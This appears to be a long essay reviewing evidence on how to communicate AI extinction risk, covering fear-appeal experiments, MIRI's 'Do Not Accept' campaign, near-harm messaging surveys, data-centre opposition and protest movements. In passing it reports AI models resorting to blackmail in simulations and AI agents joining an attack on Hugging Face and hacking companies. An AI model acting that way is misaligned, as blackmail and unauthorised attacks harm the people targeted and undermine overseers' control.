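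Messages that also told people how to protect themselves had larger effects, as Witte's theory predicts. But messages without that advice still helped, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues were more cautious in a 2013 review. They included only the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond and then measured behaviour. They found that threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond.

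Both reviews drew on topics such as smoking, safe driving and sexally transmitted infections, where people can usually protect themselves, whereas nobody can protect themselves against a superintelligence. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages had larger effects when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they asked for repeated effort. That favours asking people to sign a petition over asking them to commit to lasting activism, although one signature accomplishes far less than one vaccination.

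### Experiments with frightening messages about AI

Johanna ran the best test of fear appeals in this field for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, funded by Lightspeed Grants, a programme that supports work on humanity's long-term future. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read no article about AI risk, and each of the other three read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

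The fear article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. It also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI compared with the control group. Average support was highest among participants who read the hope article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Participants found the fear article less credible. Those who expected regulation to work supported it more, as Witte's theory would predict, but people who already liked regulation may have been more inclined to believe that it works.

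The fear and hope articles each slightly increased people's stated intention to read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it within six months. Johanna warns that she tested too many outcomes without firm predictions. She also used only one article for each emotion, so the results might reflect another difference between the texts. Even so, because people were randomly assigned to articles, this is the strongest available evidence that a frightening article raises concern about extinction, at least briefly.

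The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys on news articles and videos had no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence. In the first, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% among 500 American and Dutch participants. Videos had a larger effect than articles. In an April 2023 follow-up, the Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven items each, with 50 people per item. Before and after, it asked them to name the three most likely causes of extinction, estimate the probability that AI would cause it, and rate their concern from 0 to 10.

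| Item | Share who ranked AI higher or newly mentioned it | Rise in mean probability (percentage points) | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
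| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | Between about 30% and 48% | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on Hinton's warning | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video of the White House's response | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |

In the bluntest of the seven articles, Yudkowsky argued that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. His article produced the largest rise in estimated probability, but *The Economist*'s did slightly better on the other two measures. With 50 readers each, the difference between 52% and 48% is two people. The study found no sign that readers dismissed the blunt article, but it isn't good evidence that they found it more persuasive than a measured one.

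The Observatory suggests that trust in the outlet explains much of the pattern, since more than 80% of readers had some trust in the four best performers, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. As in the first study, the items differed in too many other ways to test that explanation. The Observatory deserves credit for publishing the result even though its director, Otto Barten, had co-written one of the two articles with the smallest rise in estimated probability.

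The two rounds also asked participants, before showing them any material, to name three possible causes of extinction. The share who named AI rose from about 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, as ChatGPT spread and the press covered it heavily.

A more recent experiment shows which opinions a frightening text changes. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views of it, and found little immediate effect. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all, they gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet and analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a comprehension test. The packet contained excerpts from a report on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of AI models that resorted to blackmail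 in simulations.

After reading it, people viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times as probable if views had changed as if they had not. For safety testing, the figure was about 37. Views on who bears responsibility for AI's harms and on whether AI will replace workers hardly changed.

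The result for loss of human control, the subject closest to extinction, was inconclusive, perhaps partly because the survey statements changed. Before reading, participants judged mild statements, such as that people may rely on AI too much, and afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Someone who had become more afraid could therefore agree less with the second set than with the first. The questions about safety testing also changed, but those about society and about replacing workers stayed the same, so those results are easier to trust.

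Advocates sometimes cite more dramatic results from a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. He gave each of 100 people, 20 of them his friends and relatives, one of four short texts. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson had no control group and didn't measure concern beforehand. He relied on asking people how much the text had affected them, which encourages polite answers. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, but if all four texts were equally effective, chance would produce differences in concern at least that large about 18% of the time. The pilot is useful for choosing what to test next, but it doesn't justify Wilson's description of the effect as a "definitive finding".

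### What disaster films changed

A film can show millions of people what a catastrophe would look like. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors slowly die of radiation sickness. Supporters and opponents of nuclear disarmament both expected it to transform public opinion.

Researchers at George Washington University polled people before and after the broadcast and found very little change. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after and did find effects, but some of these depended on how viewers reacted to the film and on the discussion surrounding it. Two days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament voted to accept new American nuclear missiles.

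The film's most important viewer may have been Ronald Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. But he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and a new Soviet leader had made agreement possible, so the film may deserve less credit for the treaty than advocates like to give it.

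The effect on ordinary viewers is better documented for *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a film in which climate change abruptly freezes much of the northern hemisphere. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate, surveyed Americans and found that 83% of those who had seen it were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Viewers were also more likely to say they would take political action. People who buy tickets to a climate film may already be more worried, although Leiserowitz tried to account for such differences. Only about one adult in ten saw the film, so it barely changed opinion in the country as a whole.

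In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema audiences before and after the same film. Viewers came out more concerned and more motivated to act, but they rated extreme events caused by climate change as less likely than they had before watching. The spectacle seems to have made the danger look like fiction. Many also didn't know how to act on their motivation. A film about AI carries the same risk, because decades of killer-robot films have taught audiences to treat the subject as entertainment. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about people's hopes and fears for AI.

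### The "Do Not Accept" campaign

In November 2026 MIRI began its own campaign to reach a mass audience, working with an agency called Don't Panic. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to online without reading. It lists five terms that, it argues, AI companies have committed the public to: the companies' AIs are already escaping control, nobody understands how they work, the companies keep breaking their safety commitments, the technology "will very likely kill everyone", and nobody can stop because someone else might build it first. Visitors can watch a short film, read the evidence for each term and sign a refusal.

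The site supports some of its claims better than others. As evidence that AI is escaping control, it cites a specific recent case in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It lists ten examples of broken promises, including Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop a pledge to pause development. The claim that AI will very likely kill everyone relies heavily on public statements, including a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 700 researchers and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But a person can want to reduce the risk of extinction without thinking extinction very likely, so the signatures don't support the site's stronger claim.

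A LessWrong user, rcc (2026), soon criticized the film in *rcc's Shortform*. rcc welcomed the spending on publicity but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. In rcc's view, it makes viewers feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then asks them to stop superintelligence without explaining what that is or why it would threaten everything they love. rcc compared the film to an advertisement announcing that scientists are trying to kill you and giving a web address for details.

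One commenter replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know from films that machines might turn on humans, so an emotional opening can come before the argument. The commenter rcc answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about its mistakes, which makes the Terminator seem very far away. Another commenter thought almost any advertising was better than none, because people who never see ads about a danger may infer that few others care about it.

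In terms of Witte's theory, rcc's complaint is that the film shows how bad the threat is but gives viewers no reason to think it will happen. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion rose with the number of factual claims supports this complaint. The polls partly favour MIRI, though, because many Americans already see some risk that AI will destroy humanity, and a short film can remind them of it. The film may therefore do more to bring existing worries to mind than to create new ones.

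The website gives more attention to the public's ability to respond than many warnings do. Under the term about being unable to stop, it offers a film about a treaty and cites nuclear arms control, the small number of companies that make advanced chips, and MIRI's research on verifying an international agreement. These address doubts that a ban could work. Visitors contribute by signing with a name, an email address and a town, but the site has less to reassure those who doubt that one signature matters.

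### From concern to action

The AI experiments measured only what people said, not whether they contacted a lawmaker or joined a campaign, and none included follow-up questions weeks later. The opinion changes that Hackenburg and colleagues produced mostly disappeared within months, so the effects of a single frightening article may well fade too.

The experiments were also poorly suited to detecting avoidance. Participants had agreed to read or watch the material, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the comprehension test. At home, a frightened reader can close the page, so a blunt message could raise concern among everyone who finishes it and still lose most of its audience in the first few seconds.

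A year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared, polls still found that many people were concerned about human survival but very few ranked it among the most important issues. Blunt warnings may have contributed to the concern, but so may AI systems breaking into real companies, and no poll can separate the two causes.

MIRI could learn more from its own campaign. rcc reported plans to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York, and the website already asks signatories where they live. If MIRI chose at random which towns saw the film first, it could compare how many signatures came from those towns and from the rest. With help from local representatives, it could also compare letters from constituents.

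## Starting from harms people already feel

In its campaign, MIRI asks people to care about a danger that none of them has experienced. Other advocates, many of them just as worried about extinction, think this is the weakest way to begin. They would start with near harms, which people already experience or expect soon, such as lost jobs, damage to children and higher electricity bills. A father whose daughter talks to a chatbot every night can picture who might get hurt and name the company that should act, but he can do neither for a superintelligence that nobody has built.

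*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, sets out the second step of the argument. They expect voters who are angry about near-term harms to push AI up the political agenda, and politicians to respond with rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as compulsory safety tests before release. An advocate who cares most about extinction could therefore mention it last. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Their employers have an interest in showing that the choice of message matters.

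Many people already worry about AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, and that 69% of parents worried their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. But people also tell pollsters they are concerned about extinction, so the case for starting with near harms needs evidence that these worries lead to action more readily.

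### Reasons from psychology

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death. Terror management theory, developed in the 1980s, holds that people who are reminded of death cling harder to their existing beliefs and dismiss the reminder. The researchers infer that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will catch people's attention and then lose it.

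People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows about 1,000-fold in ten months and about 4,000-fold in twelve, but most people guess far lower. AI systems that help build their own successors might improve at a similar pace, so scenarios that depend on such rapid growth can feel like fiction.

Third, people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is called the self-reference effect. Most adults remember feeling lonely as teenagers, and any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover.

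Psychologists have tested all three ideas in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the same mechanisms govern how people respond to warnings about AI. Remembering a word because it describes you is also very different from signing a petition because a harm might reach you. The first idea fits the existing evidence worst, since frightening health messages usually persuade people and Johanna's frightening article about AI raised concern.

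The researchers count *The Day After* as a film that changed opinion and policy on nuclear weapons, although it showed destruction on a scale few viewers had experienced. They explain this awkward case in a footnote, saying that its audience had learned about Hiroshima at school and that millions of people still remembered bombed cities. That is plausible, but polls found little change in American opinion after the broadcast, so there may not be much success to explain.

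They also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 statement on extinction and that year's summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This suggests that one death can prompt people to look for a policy, but they may only have been following a news story. The researchers also warn that search figures are volatile.

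### Ranking eighteen messages

The same paper reports an October 2025 survey in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

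Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. A jobs message that appears 100 times, with 45 picks as most compelling and 10 as least, scores 0.35. An extinction message that also appears 100 times, with 15 picks as most compelling and 40 as least, scores −0.25. Because respondents have to choose, they can't call everything compelling, as they often do when they rate messages one at a time.

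Jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, which suggests that the theme matters more there than the exact words. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last overall. But existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups, although the paper's summary says it came last "across all demographics".

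Each theme had three messages, so one unpopular message could lower the theme's average a lot. Mental health scored poorly mainly because people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Better extinction messages might also have scored higher.

The larger problem is that the method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them persuades people. Each question adds a point to one message and subtracts one from another, so some messages must end up below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. The invented figures below show the percentage of people in two audiences who would sign a petition after reading each message.

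| Message | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40% | 4% |
| Children | 38% | 3% |
| Weapons | 36% | 2% |
| Extinction | 34% | 1% |

If people always pick the message most likely to persuade them as the best and the one least likely to persuade them as the worst, both audiences produce identical scores, with extinction last. Yet the extinction message persuades 34 of every 100 people in audience A, while even the top message persuades only four of every 100 in audience B. To tell the audiences apart, the researchers would have needed to count signatures and compare them with those of a group that read no message.

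Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and the researchers' focus groups gave reason to doubt those predictions when the message was about jobs. Participants cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore rank first and still lead to few letters to Congress.

### A trial with a real petition

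The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. They could also sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did. The lab registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The scores here deserve some caution because they come from a second-hand account by an advocate of starting with near harms, not from the lab's own report.

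On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Unless one knows what zero stands for on the index, the scores don't show that the environment is seven times as effective as extinction.

The second-hand account gives the index scores without the rates behind them, so the scores don't show how much the two texts differ in practice. Suppose, for example, that the index tracked petition signatures and that 30% of those who read about the environment signed. If zero on the index meant a signing rate of 25%, a score of 14 would mean 25.7%, about four percentage points below the environment text. If zero meant that nobody signed, a score of 14 would mean 4.2%, nearly 26 points below it. Only the second gap is large enough for a campaigner to build a strategy around.

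In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, the lab planned eight versions of the survey in each country. If the British trial kept eight separate groups, each had about 430 people, and the difference between two groups' signing rates would have a margin of error of roughly six points, so chance alone could explain a four-point gap. The lab also acknowledged in the proposal that messages that work in a survey might fail outside it, and listed the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation among its recent donors.

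Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. The lab had expected something like this. In a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, it had put grievance first among five ingredients of a successful movement. But because the trial assigned people to texts rather than emotions, it can't show that making people angry leads them to act. People who sign petitions may get angry about politics more easily. The trial also linked action to harms happening now and to concern for other people, both of which favour a focus on near harms over a superintelligence that may arrive years from now.

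Jobs came first in the American results but well behind the environment in the British ones, perhaps partly because the American test had no environmental theme. Extinction came last in both. Two teams found this in different countries with different methods, so extinction is fairly likely to be a poor opening for a general audience. It is much less certain how poor, because we can't tell from either set of scores how far extinction messages moved people compared with no message.

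### Whether one fear crowds out another

Some critics want to keep extinction out of public debate for a different reason. They argue that discussing it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and suits the companies responsible. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most were American, and 1,500 were British.

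Two political scientists at the University of Zurich randomly assigned people to read either five headlines with short introductions or nothing. One group's headlines described AI as a catastrophic risk, another's covered present harms, and a third's covered benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not tone.

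Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on views of present harms varied between experiments. In the first, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the drop fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no clear change.

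The results therefore show no consistent distraction effect, though they don't rule out a small one. People in every group still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe. This gives advocates one less reason to avoid talking about extinction, since mentioning it probably won't make listeners care less about deepfakes or lost jobs.

Institutions may behave differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. A minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose which concerns it addresses, even though a reader can worry about two at once.

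### The fight over data centres

The largest movement against the AI industry opposes data centres, and it grew with little help from people who worry about extinction. Residents across the United States are organising because of electricity bills, water, noise and land. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, tracks the disputes and sells detailed reports on them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Data Center Watch had counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later.

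The table gives the project's estimates of how much construction local opposition has blocked or delayed. The 2025 figures come from a May article in Fortune (2026), those for early 2026 from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and the latest from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
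| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

"Blocked or delayed" covers very different outcomes. Fortune reported more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter, so most of the 75 projects may still go ahead. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began a few weeks after residents voted against it.

The fall in the second quarter could mean that the movement had peaked, or that developers had fewer projects left to lose in hostile places. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) described state and local governments restricting data centres before any developer had proposed one. By then, New York had announced the first statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres, and a statewide ban in Maine had earlier fallen one vote short in the lower house.

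The November elections showed that the issue could also win votes. Local measures to restrict data centres were on 41 ballots in ten states, and *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reported that voters approved 40 of them. Such measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already strong, so other towns might vote differently. But these were votes on binding rules, which makes them stronger evidence of mobilisation than a survey of intentions.

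Candidates also took up the cause. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, the Democrat who won the Senate race had called for ending the state's data-centre tax exemption, which may cost $3.3 billion. The new governor had demanded a moratorium until legislators could agree on restrictions. Data centres were one part of their platforms, so both could have won for other reasons.

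It is less clear that the voters were reacting to harms they had felt. An advisory firm's report, covered by Fortune (2026) in June, found that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. Some of the rest may blame data centres for their electricity bills, which can rise across a whole region. Others may see data centres as a symbol of broader grievances. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the economic impact of AI development among voters' concerns, alongside energy bills and land use. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw "the same people who are closing our schools" giving billions to data centres.

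His remark fits a suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that most people see AI as one part of an economy that already treats them badly, not as a separate problem. If so, the lesson of the data-centre fights for advocates may be that distance matters less than having an opponent and a decision that residents can influence, such as a vote that a planning board has to hold on a known date.

### Whether near harms lead on to larger ones

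This helps with existential risk only if the movement's effects extend beyond the harms that started it. People who come to distrust AI companies over one harm might more readily believe warnings about another, or laws written for present harms might turn out to cover catastrophic ones too.

The best evidence for the first way is the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation, which Lichtenberg attributed partly to the existing backlash against data centres. But this is one journalist's interpretation of one event, and AI models had broken into a real company that July, which may also have contributed to the reaction. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read only about present harms, but their article focuses on the effects of reading about catastrophe. No published experiment appears to have shown people a present harm and then checked weeks later whether they took extinction more seriously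 or supported stricter rules for the most advanced models.

For the second way, Trippenbach and colleagues point to environmental politics, where air quality, wildlife and energy began as separate causes and later became a single agenda. They think the deaths of young chatbot users could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All four would be useful against catastrophic risks. They call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction, and concede that campaigns might go no further than age limits for chatbots.

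The death of 14-year-old Molly Russell in 2017, after she had viewed posts about self-harm, turned public attention in Britain to what social media shows children. The Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, imposed duties that reached far beyond that case, and ministers have since moved to bring AI chatbots under it. But the act still deals with what users see and do online. It doesn't require a company to find out whether its most powerful model could escape human control, and a separate British bill on advanced AI has stalled.

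In 2025 California passed one law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A legislature can therefore deal with both kinds of harm in the same year, which should somewhat reassure people who fear that one must displace the other. But the two bills had separate histories, and SB 53 grew out of the failed SB 1047, which concerned catastrophic risk from the start, so the California case doesn't show that concern for children produced the law on catastrophe.

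### Getting the wrong laws

A movement built on near-term harms will ask for remedies to those harms. Lorraine McAvoy, who lives near a disputed data centre, complained to local media that the cost of new infrastructure falls on "the consumers of the utility". A company could meet her objection by paying for the power lines. Her bill would stop rising and she might stop going to meetings, but the company would still train the same AI system there. When the chatbot company Character.AI faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. That may have protected children, but it created no institution that could inspect a superintelligence.

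Limits on construction are more closely linked to existential risk, because training the most advanced systems takes enormous computing power. A moratorium covering enough places might slow the race, but a local one may only move the building to another county or country. The largest American technology companies have set aside $725 billion for investment this year, most of it for data centres, so they can afford to look for more welcoming towns.

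Supporters of the strategy reply that voters only need to pressure politicians to act, and specialists can then draft rules that serve more than one purpose. For example, a government office that tests chatbots for their effects on children could later test for loss of control. This is partly right, since expanding an office is easier than founding one. But the two kinds of testing need different skills, and an expert on adolescent mental health can't judge whether a model would deceive the people supervising it. Politicians also tend to do what angry voters asked for, so an advocate who wants audits has to make them one of the campaign's demands before politicians settle for something easier.

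### Honesty about motives

MIRI objects that audiences can tell when someone is steering them. Suppose an advocate who thinks AI will probably kill everyone goes to a town meeting to complain about its water use, because that complaint did well in a survey. Her neighbours would have reason to feel used if they found out. Opponents of regulation could also use her as an example, since they already describe concern about AI as the product of a well-funded network of "doomers".

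A campaigner whose main worry is existential risk may argue against a local data centre by citing its water use. If she thinks the town really would lose too much water, and would oppose the data centre on that ground alone, she is telling the truth about one of her reasons. If she privately thinks the water use is trivial, she is deceiving people even if every figure she quotes is correct. She should also be willing to give her main reason when someone asks. Recruiting parents to a campaign about chatbots and later using their names to demand a worldwide halt to superintelligence would be dishonest by any of these standards.

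An open coalition avoids most of the problem. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt because of the risk of extinction, also lists job losses, disinformation and deepfakes on its website as reasons for a pause. An illustrator who joins because AI is taking her commissions can see from the start what else the group fears and support a pause without sharing that fear. Some people who think talk of extinction is overblown say they would join a movement against harms they can see, but never one devoted solely to preventing extinction.

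The founders of such an alliance give up some control over where it goes. Members who joined over their jobs may prefer retraining money to a pause, and may get their way if they outnumber the founders. They may also leave once their own complaint is settled. Trippenbach and colleagues accept part of this when they say that campaigners must deliberately connect each near-term harm to wider reform. At some point the advocate at the town meeting has to bring up the larger danger herself, and the illustrator and the neighbours may not agree with her.

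## Protest and disruption

Coalitions such as PauseAI's are most visible when they march, and the case for protest begins with its ability to attract news coverage. A warning that AI could kill everyone is no longer new once it has been reported, so an editor has little reason to run it again. A protest outside an AI company's office is a new event, with a crowd to photograph and a conflict to report. *One year of PauseAI UK* lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered a London march of about 300 people in February 2026. A letter signed by 300 unknown people would probably have received less coverage.

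Some activists think a single march is too easy to ignore. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, was so frustrated by a short PauseAI protest that in 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes him as saying that activists put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

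Confrontation might also help groups that avoid it. An official who has just read about activists blocking an AI company's doors may find a charity's request for mandatory safety tests mild by comparison. Researchers call the confrontational wing of a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it makes moderates look reasonable or the whole movement look extreme.

### AI protests from 2023 to 2026

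Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that only two people took part in PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the far larger march of February 2026, which PauseAI UK organised with Pull the Plug, a new group whose co-founders include a founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

In March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Stop the AI Race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a mostly male crowd with a cautious demand that each company's chief executive promise to pause if all the others do. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at a September rally of the same name, nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

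The largest protest since then was probably PauseAI's London rally in November. Mills (2026) puts attendance at around 1,000 in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, but the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı mentions only hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

| Date | Protest | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK, outside Google DeepMind, London | 2 |
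| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | A few dozen |
| 2025 | Hunger strikes in the San Francisco Bay Area, the UK and India | A handful |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at its peak |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, outside Anthropic, San Francisco | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, outside a software conference, San Francisco | About two dozen |
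| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | Hundreds to around 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds |

These counts are rough. For the February march, a PauseAI press release (2026) reported "more than 300" people, Pull the Plug estimated 500 over the whole day, and a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered thousands.

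PauseAI UK believes its protests double in size about every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February, that would give roughly 700 by late November, which is compatible with both reports of the November rally. Joseph Miller, the group's director, has said that nobody should take the seven-month figure seriously as a specific number. Even at that rate, a crowd of 1,000 would take almost six years to grow to a million. In the group's own scenario for a march of that size, a serious AI accident brings people out.

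People in a large crowd may also be protesting about things other than extinction. At the February march, three picture-book authors and illustrators feared for their work, and many others complained about data centres. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the invitation to the December march, lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and damage to the environment, but not extinction.

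The hunger strikers had a narrower aim. They wanted the companies to stop developing superintelligence, and they made this demand at the companies' offices rather than to a government. Trazzi fasted for a week. A fast, like Coxon's lost shares, is good evidence of sincerity, but no company stopped its work.

PauseAI gained far more supporters from the news than from any of these protests. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and the warnings from Anthropic staff. The group demonstrated at Downing Street after this surge, which gave journalists another reason to print the warnings. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) put Evan Hubinger's estimate in its headline about the protest. PauseAI UK would not be disappointed that the news drew more people than its protests, since it leaves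 mass persuasion to others and sees its job as organising people who are already concerned.

### Experiments on disruptive climate protest

No published study appears to have measured whether an AI protest changed public opinion. The best evidence comes from Britain's climate movement, whose activists have blocked motorways and thrown soup at paintings.

The largest experiment tested what people learn about such protests from the press. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew a random sample of 100, weighted towards those with more readers. They then compared 2,573 adults who had just read one of these articles with 649 who had read none.

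| Measure | Without an article | Reported change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top problem facing the UK | 13% | Up 13% |
| Supported three environmental policies on average | 47% | Up 3% |
| Agreed with "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | Down 5% |

Readers were no more worried about climate change and no more willing to act. Vandeweerdt's post doesn't make clear whether the changes are percentage points or proportions of the starting figure. The share naming the environment doubled to 26% if they are percentage points, but rose only to about 15% if they are proportions. Percentage points are more likely, because the post describes the result as outside the margin of error, and a rise to 15% would be too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. Even if the changes are percentage points, the rise in policy support is small enough to need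 caution.

AI advocates most want a rise in salience, because so many people already tell pollsters they are concerned. But someone who has just read about an environmental protest will naturally think of the environment when asked to name a problem, and may have forgotten it within days. The researchers don't know whether the effects of many articles add up or each one fades before the next. They also note that British attitudes to the environment moved in the wrong direction over the same period.

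*Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) studied Extinction Rebellion's protest of April 2019, when the group blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days and police made more than 1,000 arrests. A polling company questioned 832 people before the protest, 540 of them during it and 442 about a month later. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%. Concern about the environment rose slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations, which means the average person afterwards was more concerned than about 56% of people had been before. Average support for the disruption didn't clearly change, but opinions about it moved further apart.

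An experiment with 1,441 other people helps to explain the split. During the first two days of the protest, each saw a BBC report, a *Daily Mail* article, a video made by Extinction Rebellion or an unrelated clip about Shakespeare's house. The Extinction Rebellion video raised support for disruption considerably, and the BBC report raised it a little. The *Daily Mail* article did not raise support, and it slightly reduced people's willingness to take part in activism.

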